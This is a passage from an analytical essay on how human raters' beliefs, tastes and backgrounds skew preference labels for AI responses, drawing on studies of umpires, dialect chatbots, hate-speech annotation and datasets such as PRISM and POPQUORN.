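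On this reasoning, the umpire result is evidence for taste-based discrimination. Parsons and colleagues interpret it the same way, writing that umpires express racial or ethnic preferences. But monitoring might also make umpires concentrate harder, which would shrink a gap caused by beliefs too. Those beliefs would have to be odd to explain the original pattern, since umpires of each group would need to think better of their own group's pitchers.

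The result may not be real. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, had doubts about the working paper. Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012), in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, analysed nearly 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008. In simple comparisons by race, umpires seemed, if anything, to favour pitchers of other races. In a regression that did not adjust for individual pitchers, umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race. The effect disappeared when the regression gave each pitcher his own baseline, probably because pitchers who throw many strikes happened to share the umpire's race more often.

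Tainsky and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how many baselines each pitcher is given. With a single baseline, cameras make no significant difference to how umpires treat pitchers of their own race. With two, one for parks with cameras and one for parks without, the difference becomes significant. Using two is defensible because pitchers may throw differently where cameras watch the umpire, but a finding about cameras should not depend so heavily on this choice.

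Some of the groups were also very small. From 2004 to 2008, Black umpires called only about 2,550 pitches by Black pitchers. If a third of those were called strikes, the strike rate would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points from chance alone, roughly as large as the differences between umpires that both research teams were trying to detect.

### Rules that limit discretion

In Brazil, national rules pushed public employers towards more impartial hiring methods. Mocanu (2022), in *Designing Gender Equity*, found that women's applications, scores and chances of being hired all rose when evaluators had less discretion. The size of the effect depended on whether employers complied by adding new tests or by changing or dropping existing ones.

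This evidence comes from real jobs and fits the claim that discretion widens gaps. But replacing an interview with a written exam also gives evaluators a clearer signal, removes chances to act on dislike, and measures different skills. If the exam also hides names, evaluators can no longer act on either beliefs about women or dislike of them. More women may also apply because they expect fairer treatment, which changes the applicant pool. Any of these changes could raise women's share of jobs even if statistical discrimination did not cause the original gap.

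### Gaps in objective measures

Research on job performance has mostly found that group gaps are no larger in supervisors' ratings of workers than in counts of output, errors or absences. If discretion widened gaps, the ratings should show larger ones. Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986), in *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, combined studies that reported both kinds of measure and found that the average gap between Black and white workers was almost the same on each. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic Group Differences in Measures of Job Performance*, found that gaps on objective measures of work quality, work quantity and absenteeism were very similar to those on subjective measures, or somewhat larger.

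McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black-White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, estimated the average gap at 0.27 standard deviations in favour of white workers. The gap varied most with the type of performance measured and how much cognitive skill the measure required. A comparison of objective and subjective measures can therefore mislead if the objective measures test knowledge and the ratings cover teamwork or effort.

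No evaluator chooses the number in an objective measure, so a gap in it isn't evaluator bias. The gap may reflect differences in training, schooling or experience, including differences caused by earlier discrimination. It may also reflect unequal conditions at work, such as a salesperson's territory or customers who prefer white staff. Parsons and colleagues argue, for example, that baseball pitchers who expect a biased umpire throw more pitches over the middle of the plate, where the umpire has less to judge. Those pitches are easier to hit, so a biased umpire can worsen a pitcher's record on measures that look objective.

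The objective gap therefore doesn't measure what the subjective gap would be without bias. Suppose supervisors underrate Black workers by 0.1 standard deviations, and the true gap is 0.3 on output but 0.2 on the wider range of things supervisors consider. Both measures then show a gap of 0.3, so comparing them doesn't reveal the bias.

The meta-analyses also compare whole groups, while the theory concerns people whose work is equally good. An evaluator with an accurate belief gets each group's average right, so acting on that belief adds nothing to the raw gap. A false belief does add to the gap: if the true gap is 0.3, but the supervisor believes it is 0.6 and gives that belief and the signal equal weight, the average gap in ratings is 0.45.

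The meta-analyses are still relevant because they report gaps in standard deviations, which statistical discrimination affects. An evaluator who pulls every rating towards a group average also makes the ratings within each group more alike. Suppose the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations and the noise in the evaluator's signal varies as much as true performance does within each group. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 0.71 within each group, and the standardised gap rises to 0.42. So even accurate statistical discrimination should produce a larger standardised gap in ratings than in a perfect objective measure, and the research does not generally find this. If supervisors instead reported their impressions unadjusted, noise would raise the standard deviation to 1.41 and shrink the standardised gap to 0.21.

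Most plausibly, supervisors who have watched someone work for months rely little on group averages, or their biases are small compared with the other causes of these gaps. The first explanation is consistent with the theory, since months of observation should produce a fairly precise signal. A rater with a few minutes to compare two long answers is more like Quinn's teachers or someone looking at flashing dots. Still, the meta-analyses are strong evidence against the claim that human judgement always widens group gaps and objective scoring always narrows them.

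The same mistake is possible with AI responses. Suppose a language model writes correct code 80 percent of the time when its comments are in standard American English and 70 percent when they are in African American English. Automatic tests will show a 10-point gap with no rater involved. If raters also prefer the programs with standard comments, they may only be noticing that more of those programs work. A developer therefore can't detect label skew by checking whether the gap in human labels is larger than the gap in test results.

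## What experiments on annotators show about group cues and instructions

Some of the experiments below vary the dialect of an AI response. Others vary what raters know about a writer, how confident a text sounds, or the instructions raters receive. None tests the theory's central prediction, because that would require varying both a group cue in AI responses and how easily raters can check the responses' quality.

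### A chatbot in two dialects

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a direct test. The participants were 498 Black Americans who speak African American English. Each watched two short videos and answered ten hard questions about each video, such as what colour a woman's watch was. A simulated AI agent offered suggestions in standard American English for one video and in African American English for the other. Participants saw only how each suggestion began, for example "Of course, I think it's" or "Fa sho, I feel like it's". They then chose whether to use the agent's hidden answer or work out the answer themselves. They were told they would gain points for accepting a correct answer and lose points for accepting a wrong one.

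Basoah and colleagues analysed the 399 participants who recognised the dialect. These participants accepted 72.0 percent of the suggestions in standard American English and 68.4 percent of those in African American English. Seventy percent said they preferred the agent that used standard American English. In a parallel experiment, speakers of Queer slang split almost evenly between a slang-using agent and a standard one.

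A 70 percent preference is a large skew, but it doesn't show how strongly participants felt, because even a slight expectation can decide a choice between agents whose answers are hidden. Acceptance rates are better evidence of beliefs about accuracy, because the scoring gave participants a reason to accept only answers they thought were probably right. Those rates differed by only 3.5 percentage points, so participants may have preferred the standard agent mostly for reasons other than accuracy. The small gap could still understate differences in expected accuracy, which would change the decisions only of participants who were close to undecided.

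Even the small gap may not come from dialect alone. The translation changed "I'm fairly certain it's" to "kinda certain it's", which may sound less sure. Participants who trusted the second version less could have been responding to how confident it sounded.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested complete responses. They had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations, in settings such as healthcare, shopping and companionship, in African American English at three strengths. The rewrites were meant to change the style but not the meaning. Twelve university students who often speak African American English then scored the versions on five-point scales. The standard American English version had the highest average on every measure, and the version with the strongest dialect did worst. Standard American English had substantial leads in trustworthiness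 and in how well the chatbot suited its role.

The results were different when eight raters heard the chatbot speak. A synthetic African American voice reading standard wording scored higher than a standard American voice reading the same words, including on role appropriateness and how much raters wanted to engage with it. When the African American voice used a little African American English, it still scored higher on warmth than the standard voice.

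### Bias, quality, or who should speak that way

The raters in both experiments spoke the dialect themselves, so prejudice from outsiders can't explain their choices, but they may have absorbed some of the stigma attached to it. One of Basoah's participants felt that the agent using African American English did not "know how to speak proper English".

The spoken results count against the idea that the raters generally disliked Black speakers or had a low opinion of their ability. A voice can suggest a speaker's race at least as clearly as spelling does, and here it raised the scores. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only eight raters and some of them had not taken part in the written experiment.

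Raters may also have noticed real differences in quality. The strongest rewrites relied on respelling words to imitate pronunciation, with an average of more than three respellings per turn. Raters thought these rewrites preserved the original meaning less well. Some raters said the chatbots sounded like young men, although the prompts had asked for a middle-aged woman. Finch and colleagues suspect that the respellings made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive.

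Other dialects have the same problem. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine national varieties of English conducted with native linguists, found that earlier methods often produced exaggerated or outdated text. Raters judged the study's own version more natural in 98.8 percent of comparisons. The study did not cover African American English, but it shows how much the reaction to a "dialect" response can depend on how well it is written.

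But better writing might not remove the preference for standard American English. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of interviews and social media posts, without saying which a language model had written. On average, they found the models' African American English about as authentic as the human originals, and mostly neither mocking nor offensive. One model's social media posts were an exception. In a separate survey, 104 Black Americans tended to want standard American English from AI in formal settings such as email. They were more open to African American English in casual settings, and many wanted to choose for themselves.

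So people can find a text authentic and still not want it from an AI assistant at work. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues made a similar distinction, rating how common each grammatical feature was among speakers and, separately, whether a language model should use it. All of them rated the filler word "like" as common in speech but unsuitable for a model. For some dialects, they thought models should avoid up to 90 percent of the features in a standard catalogue.

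The low ratings in Finch's written experiment probably reflect both poor imitation of the dialect and raters' views about how a chatbot should speak. Raters may also have believed the dialect versions were lower in quality, since they trusted them less even though the content was supposed to be the same. Researchers could test this by telling raters that both versions had passed the same fact check, which should close any gap in trust caused by doubts about accuracy. They could also attribute the same text to either a Black writer or an AI model. If raters object mainly to a machine using the dialect, they should object less when the text is attributed to the writer.

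A preference that varies with the setting makes it harder to compare checkable and open-ended tasks. This preference, which the model treats as a taste, may be stronger in formal work, which includes much of the code and factual writing whose quality people can check. Suppose raters have a taste of 0.1 for standard American English in formal tasks, where signal precision is 4, and none in casual ones, where precision is 1. Suppose they also hold a false belief worth 0.2 about the dialect, but only in casual tasks. If the responses were equally good, the skew would be 7.0 points in the formal tasks and 5.6 in the casual ones. A researcher who compared only those two numbers would see no sign of the belief.

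Not every skew of this kind is a mistake, since raters who choose for themselves are entitled to prefer a chatbot that uses standard American English. But as with formality, a single reward score would override the preference of the 30 percent of Basoah's participants who preferred African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give text in this dialect lower scores, but the raters' reasons can't be inferred from a score.

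### Telling raters who is speaking

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave raters more information about the group. They first found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled offensive or abusive in two widely used datasets. A classifier trained on one of them wrongly flagged 46 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English associated with white Americans.

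They then ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Raters saw the tweet alone, the tweet with its likely dialect, or the tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Raters said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

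| What raters saw | Offensive to the rater | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often raters thought a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced how often they were offended themselves.

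A simple belief model does not easily explain this result. If raters believed that Black authors write more offensive tweets, learning an author's likely race should have raised the ratings. If they had already guessed the race from the wording, being told it should not have changed the ratings. A belief that Black authors write less offensive tweets would fit the result, but there is no evidence that raters held that belief beforehand.

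A different kind of belief explains the result better. Sap and colleagues point out that some words are insults when outsiders use them but harmless among speakers of African American English. Suppose a word is offensive in 80 percent of the tweets where outsiders use it and 10 percent of the tweets where speakers of the dialect do. A rater who thinks the two kinds of author are equally likely will put the chance of offence at 45 percent, while one who is 90 percent sure that the author speaks the dialect will put it at 17 percent. The second rater is using group membership to fill in missing information, as in statistical discrimination, but the belief is about what a word means rather than how the group behaves on average.

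The same kind of misunderstanding could affect preference labels. Suppose a rater mistakes ordinary grammar in African American English for carelessness, so that the signal from every response in that dialect is too low by an amount *m*. If the rater expects the same quality from both dialects and compares two equally good responses, the one in standard American English wins with probability

$$P(\text{standard response wins}) = \Phi\!\left(m\sqrt{\frac{\tau_\eta}{2}}\right)$$

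If *m* is 0.2, the standard response wins 52.8 percent of the time at a signal precision of 0.25, 55.6 percent at 1 and 61.1 percent at 4. A belief of 0.2 produced the same win rates earlier, but there they fell as precision rose. Here, higher precision makes the rater's impressions more consistent, and the rater relies on them more even though they are consistently wrong. Longer or closer reading could therefore increase this skew, while teaching raters how the dialect works should reduce it.

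Sap's experiment can't show that better understanding caused the drop, because the extra instructions identified a group and also told raters that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority". The version about race also included sample tweets by Black authors, labelled non-toxic. Raters may have learned something true about the dialect, or they may just have followed the new standard. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. A clearer experiment would give some raters only the author's likely dialect, others only the explanation of how words are used, and others both or neither.

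Sap and colleagues also report the effect only for tweets in African American English, so the prompts might have narrowed the gap between dialects or made raters more lenient towards all tweets.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. This is fair, since the same tweets received different labels. Ignorance of the dialect is probably not the only cause. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist.

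### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

Raters can also misjudge a response because they don't check it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Some prompts called for an authoritative or uncertain tone, and others for complex or simple language. Paid raters marked each response for several kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

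The table shows the percentage of responses with a factual error, leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Style requested | Raters reported an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported fewer errors in authoritative responses than in uncertain ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the authoritative ones. Complex language did not significantly affect the raters' reports. The researchers' figures are rough because they come from only about 60 responses in each style, but the gap between their counts and the raters' is large for every kind of response except uncertain ones.

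Raters could have checked many of these errors, since the instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for marking two responses, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. That left little time to look up facts while checking for six other kinds of error, so these raters probably had a poor signal of accuracy.

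Hosking and colleagues think raters treat confidence as a sign of truth. If so, raters are doing something very like statistical discrimination, based on writing style rather than demographic group. The raters' belief would also be inaccurate for these responses, since the uncertain ones contained fewer errors, partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

It is also possible that raters simply liked confident responses and so noticed fewer faults in them. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. In an attention check, raters saw some responses written for a different prompt. They marked these down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although the instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of accuracy, and a good one could do the same.

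The experiment shows that raters use stand-ins for accuracy. A group cue could be one of them, but the experiment didn't vary dialect or any other group cue. Hosking and colleagues cite research by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which listeners found non-native speakers less credible. A dialect could also affect ratings indirectly if raters hear it as less confident, as they may hear "kinda certain". Researchers could test whether dialect matters by putting the same factual errors into equally assertive responses in two dialects and counting how many errors raters report in each. If raters reported more in African American English, each error would be real, but the labels would still be unfair because raters had missed the same errors in the other version.

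### Agreement can rise while a bias remains

Developers can use written guidelines, a list of separate questions, or a rubric that defines each score to try to make raters more consistent. They can easily judge whether this works by measuring agreement between raters, which requires no correct answers, but measuring a group gap takes a controlled experiment.

In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters answered a separate yes-or-no question for each of ten kinds of error. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which the researchers describe as good. But in the later experiment, which used a similar procedure, raters reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers found in responses with no requested style. Raters can agree that a response contains no error because they have all missed it.

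The agreement score can also be high when raters notice different errors. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which stays high if nearly every answer is "no". Raters who each flagged a random 16 percent of responses would score about 0.63, almost the same as the score for factual errors.

In paired comparisons, a shared bias can create agreement between raters. Two unbiased raters who see equally good responses will agree half the time. If each has a 70 percent chance of choosing the response in standard American English, they will agree 58 percent of the time, and if the chance is 90 percent, 82 percent of the time.

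Guidelines can also raise agreement by helping raters judge quality more precisely. The effect on the skew then depends on what causes the skew. The table compares two levels of signal precision. It shows agreement among unbiased raters on pairs in which one response is better by one unit, and skews, in percentage points, for pairs of equally good responses.

| | Precision of 1 | Precision of 4 |
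|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 64% | 86% |
| Skew from a belief of 0.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Skew from a taste of 0.1 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Skew from misreading a dialect by 0.2 | 5.6 | 11.1 |

Agreement among annotators can improve by the same amount whether skew halves or doubles. The high agreement among HelpSteer3-Preference raters, for example, therefore doesn't show whether a group cue changed their choices.

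A rubric can lead many raters to apply the same bias. Raters using Hosking's list checked whether a response was "grammatically incorrect" or had spelling mistakes. Any rater who takes standard American English as the only correct grammar would mark down African American English on this item. Finch and colleagues also asked about grammar, but their raters knew the dialect and gave its milder versions high scores. A developer could state in the guidelines that dialect features are not errors, much as Sap's instructions did for certain words.

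The questions raters answer first can also affect their overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from one group that had checked for specific errors and from another that had not. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Asking about accuracy first might therefore reduce the effect of a rater's dislike of a dialect, while asking about professional tone might increase it.

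Quinn's encouraging result with a rubric for teachers may not carry over to dialect, because the only group cue in that study was a name. Dialect is part of the writing that raters have to score, so they can't ignore it when the rubric covers grammar or tone.

Developers could test new guidelines by randomly assigning raters to the old or new version and mixing matched pairs of responses into their ordinary work. Each pair would contain equally accurate responses in two dialects, written and checked by people who speak them. Developers could then compare how often raters prefer each dialect under each version, and separately check whether raters agree with each other more under the new one.

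## What records of labels show about raters from different groups

The annotation experiments controlled what raters saw, but most did not compare raters from different groups. Other datasets record each rater's age, gender, ethnicity or beliefs alongside the labels. They can show how much groups of raters differ and on which tasks, but they are weaker evidence of why, because the groups also differ in schooling, experience and sometimes the questions they chose to ask.

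### Preferences between AI models

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 68,371 scored responses.

Different groups raised somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted each one. About 11 percent of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected by chance. For example, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did. Two groups could therefore rate a model differently because they asked it different things. But individuals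 who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, also disagreed about the answers.

Some models' ranks varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. But ranks can exaggerate small differences, because a model may pass several others with nearly the same score. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, noise alone made the ten best models hard to separate.

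A larger study, HUMAINE, comes from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report 119,890 judgements of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models, then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

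A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from each group, so unequal noise probably doesn't explain why the differences were largest for age. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups.

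Raters declared ties in 10 percent of the overall verdicts but 65 percent of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that an ordinary conversation may reveal too little about safety. Only the second explanation would mean that raters had a poor signal of quality, so a tie rate can't be used to measure signal precision.

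The split by age is more informative. On communication style, raters in every age group called a tie 17 to 20 percent of the time. On task performance and reasoning, ties rose from 32 percent in the youngest group to 39 percent in the oldest. Raters found it easier to decide on style, and the age groups differed less, even though many people would call style the more subjective quality. This fits the earlier argument that raters know what they enjoy reading but often can't tell whether an answer is sound. Tie rates show only how often raters made up their minds, so the groups could still have preferred different styles.

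How a developer handles ties can also change the skew in the labels. For example, a rater might have a signal precision of 0.25, expect responses with some group cue to be worse by 0.2, and declare a tie whenever the two assessments differ by less than 0.5. Given two equally good responses, only one of which has the cue, this rater declares a tie 60 percent of the time, picks the favoured response (the one without the cue) 27 percent of the time and picks the other 12 percent of the time. If the developer discards the ties, the favoured response wins 69 percent of the remaining comparisons, compared with 61 percent if the rater had been forced to choose. Counting each tie as half a win for each response lowers the figure to 58 percent.

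Raters can reveal different preferences only if the responses differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, also reports a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four responses to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses matched the values of only 41 percent of people.

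The usual way of collecting preference data can hide this variety. When a model generated four responses independently, an average of 15 percent of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 percent, and the researchers used that approach for Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons. Modest group differences in PRISM or HUMAINE may therefore partly reflect how similar the models' answers were. Similarly, a large difference in Community Alignment would not imply an equally large one in a developer's ordinary labels.

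### Do the differences shrink when answers can be checked?

If group differences between raters came only from taste or from missing information, they should be smaller on tasks with right answers. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, provide the best data for checking this. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people in four tasks:

- 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5.
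- 257 people rewrote work emails to make them more polite.
- 506 people rated the politeness of the original and rewritten emails from 1 to 5.
- 459 people answered 1,000 reading questions by highlighting words in a passage.

Pei and Jurgens recruited each set of raters through Prolific to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each task had different raters, so if the gap between groups changes from one task to another, the change could partly reflect who happened to take part.

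They estimated gaps between Black and White raters for three of the tasks. Black raters rated the same comments 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did, and the same emails 0.13 points more polite. The reading questions were scored from 0 to 1 by how closely the highlighted words matched a reference answer, and White raters scored 0.03 higher than Black raters.

Those scales aren't directly comparable, so the next table shows each gap divided by the typical spread of labels for the same item, estimated from the published standard errors. The results are approximate and in standard deviations.

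| Groups compared | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Black and Asian | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Women and men | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Graduate degree and high school | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Highest and lowest age groups | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The gap between Black and White raters is smallest on the reading questions, but the gaps by gender and education are largest there.

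Pei and Jurgens link the racial gaps in reading scores to unequal education and economic opportunity in the United States. That explanation relies on differences in raters' skill and doesn't assume that anyone holds beliefs about a group. Some of the gap may not reflect comprehension, because raters often found the right answer but highlighted too many words, which lowered their scores, and some of the reference answers were wrong.

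The gaps are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Each person rated 50 comments, but the regressions adjust only for differences between items, not for each rater's habits. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of just 0.1 after those adjustments, the true standard errors on offensiveness are about 2.4 times as large as the published ones. The gap between Black and Asian raters would then fall from 4.1 standard errors to 1.7. Such comparisons also involve few people, as *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that 65 of the 262 people who rated offensiveness were non-White.

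Small groups of raters can also create an apparent difference because an average of few ratings is noisier. The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project. White raters' average scores correlated with these at 0.66, but Black and Asian raters' at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably mostly White. However, each comment had about 6.5 White raters and only about two from all other groups combined. Given the measured agreement of 0.29 between raters, scores from a single rater per comment would correlate with the original scores at about 0.42 even if all groups held the same views.

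### How much a rater's background explains

Demographic traits usually account for a small share of the variation in labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that raters' background variables explained less than 10 percent of the variance in labels for many language tasks. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers written by therapists and by language models. The raters' age, gender and education did not significantly predict their ratings, but whether they had been in therapy did.

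Group membership can explain little of the variance in labels and still matter for training. If half the raters choose one response over another 55 percent of the time and the other half choose it 45 percent of the time, group membership explains only 1 percent of the variance, because most of the variation is within each group. Yet reward models trained separately on each half's labels would rank the two responses in opposite orders.

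When raters label tweets as sexist or not, their demographic group can strongly affect the odds of a label yet explain little of the overall variation. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variance to differences between tweets, which leaves 8 percent for demographics and random error together. Even so, the odds that a Black rater would call a given tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White rater. If a White rater had a 50 percent chance of calling a borderline tweet sexist, a Black rater's chance would be 85 percent. On a clear case, the same odds ratio would raise a chance of 99 percent only to 99.8. Differences between raters therefore change labels most often when the item is ambiguous, as they do when two responses are nearly tied.

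Demographics also often stand in for things that relate more directly to the judgement, such as a rater's habits and opinions. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a model to predict how offensive individual raters would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.88 when it was given only the text and 0.79 when it was also given the rater's demographics. Replacing the demographics with answers to a short survey about the rater's online habits and opinions gave the same error. Using both lowered it to 0.69.

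Many of the published gaps between groups would cancel in paired comparisons, as a belief about the user does. If Black raters score every email 0.13 points more polite than White raters do, both groups will still choose the same email from any pair. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, found that native English speakers labelled 16.9 percent of a set of Wikipedia comments toxic, while non-native speakers labelled 11.8 percent of the same set toxic. Women labelled 16.4 percent toxic and men 12.1 percent. These groups may rank the comments identically but use different thresholds for calling a comment toxic.

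A rater's group can change a preference label only if it affects the score of one response more than the other. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for effects that depend on both the rater and the text in D3CODE, a set of harmful-language labels, by analysing two halves of the raters separately. The only rater trait that had an effect of its own in both halves was how much moral weight the person gave to care. About 40 percent of the effects that survived the analysis combined a rater's trait with a feature of the text. Some of these combinations appeared in only one half of the raters, so developers should be wary of any found in a single sample.

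### When the text concerns a group

Target-group bias may depend on who the rater is. Research on hateful and offensive posts provides most of the evidence, because it often records both the rater's group and the group a post attacks.

In one of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated how offensive 15 posts were on a five-point scale. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, and Black raters gave those five an average of 3.85, compared with 3.59 from White raters. The ratings were much more closely related to attitudes than to race. Raters who held more racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Differences in these beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variation between raters, while the gap between Black and White raters accounts for about 1 percent. The second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, also found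 that raters with more racist beliefs rated such posts as less offensive.

An analyst who compared only racial groups would miss most of this pattern. The attitude scale does not separate the economists' two motives, because it covers both denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. A high score could therefore reflect dislike, false beliefs or both. More conservative raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, which might come from distaste for the dialect or from misunderstanding it.

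Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, came closer to measuring beliefs. They asked 857 Americans to rate the typical member of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and women, for intelligence and warmth on eight-point scales. The same people then judged whether 56 posts about those groups were hate speech. Each extra point of perceived intelligence went with 3 percent more hate labels on posts about that group, which implies about 23 percent more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Each point also went with 25 percent lower odds of disagreeing with other raters. Perceived warmth made no significant difference.

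Raters' stereotypes can predict their labels, as the theory requires, but the mechanism is less clear. A rater who thinks a group is unintelligent has no obvious reason to infer that an attack on it is less hateful, so the pattern looks more like unequal concern for different groups than like using stereotypes to fill in missing information. Davani and colleagues also chose posts on which experts had disagreed, where raters' leanings probably have the most influence.

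Trained raters may behave differently. In a larger collection of 27,665 posts labelled by 18 research assistants, posts about groups stereotyped as competent were less likely to receive a hate label. Davani and colleagues suggest that trained raters pay more attention to the usual targets of hate. The comparison is loose because they measured stereotypes from word associations in Wikipedia articles instead of asking the assistants, and the posts about these groups may have been less hateful.

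Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) conducted the widest survey of such combinations in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysing 135,556 labels by 8,472 raters on 39,565 posts. They first tested whether people see more hate in attacks on their own group than other raters do. The two sets of raters differed significantly for 16 of 29 groups. The group's own members saw more hate in ten of these cases and less in six.

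Most of these differences were mild or moderate. Giorgi and colleagues measure intensity by how one-sided the disagreements between two sets of raters are. Zero means the disagreements balance out, and 1 means one side always gives the harsher label. For most of the 16 groups, the intensity was no more than 0.25 in either direction. If two sets of raters disagree on 24 of every 100 labels, an intensity of 0.25 means one side is harsher on 15 and milder on 9, a net difference of 6 in 100.

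Giorgi and colleagues compared every type of rater with every type of target and found a significant difference in 900 of 1,950 combinations. Younger raters generally saw less hate than older ones, whatever the target. In a few extreme cases, atheists and young adults saw much less hate than other raters did in posts about people with impaired hearing or sight, although some of those comparisons rested on only a few hundred labels. The researchers call all these differences biases, but they had no correct labels to compare the ratings with, so a difference could mean that one group was too harsh, that the other was too lenient, or that both held defensible views of what counts as hate.

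### How skew can arise without a biased rater

Raters from different groups can disagree on an open question without discriminating. For example, raters in POPQUORN may have grown up with different norms for a polite email, but each could apply their own norm to every email, whoever wrote it.

Such honest differences can still produce label skew when one group supplies most of the labels. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comfort after a death, and raters compare two equally good replies, one secular and one that refers to faith. The reference to faith is a group cue. The secular reply is preferred by 70 percent of raters in group X and 20 percent in group Y. Each rater picks the reply they would rather receive. The table shows how often the secular reply wins, depending on the mix of raters and on how the developer combines the judgements of five raters drawn at random for each pair.

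| How the developer combines labels | 80% X, 20% Y | 50% X, 50% Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every individual label | 60% | 45% |
| Takes the majority verdict | 68% | 41% |
| Keeps only pairs where at least four agree | 79% | 34% |

In the first pool, the reply that refers to faith loses 60 percent of the time, although neither reply is better and no rater has judged anyone by their group. With an equal mix of raters, the same opinions favour the reply that refers to faith. Majority voting increases the first pool's skew from 10 points to 18, and discarding contested pairs raises it to 29. Filters such as the one Wang and colleagues applied to HelpSteer3-Preference could have a similar effect.

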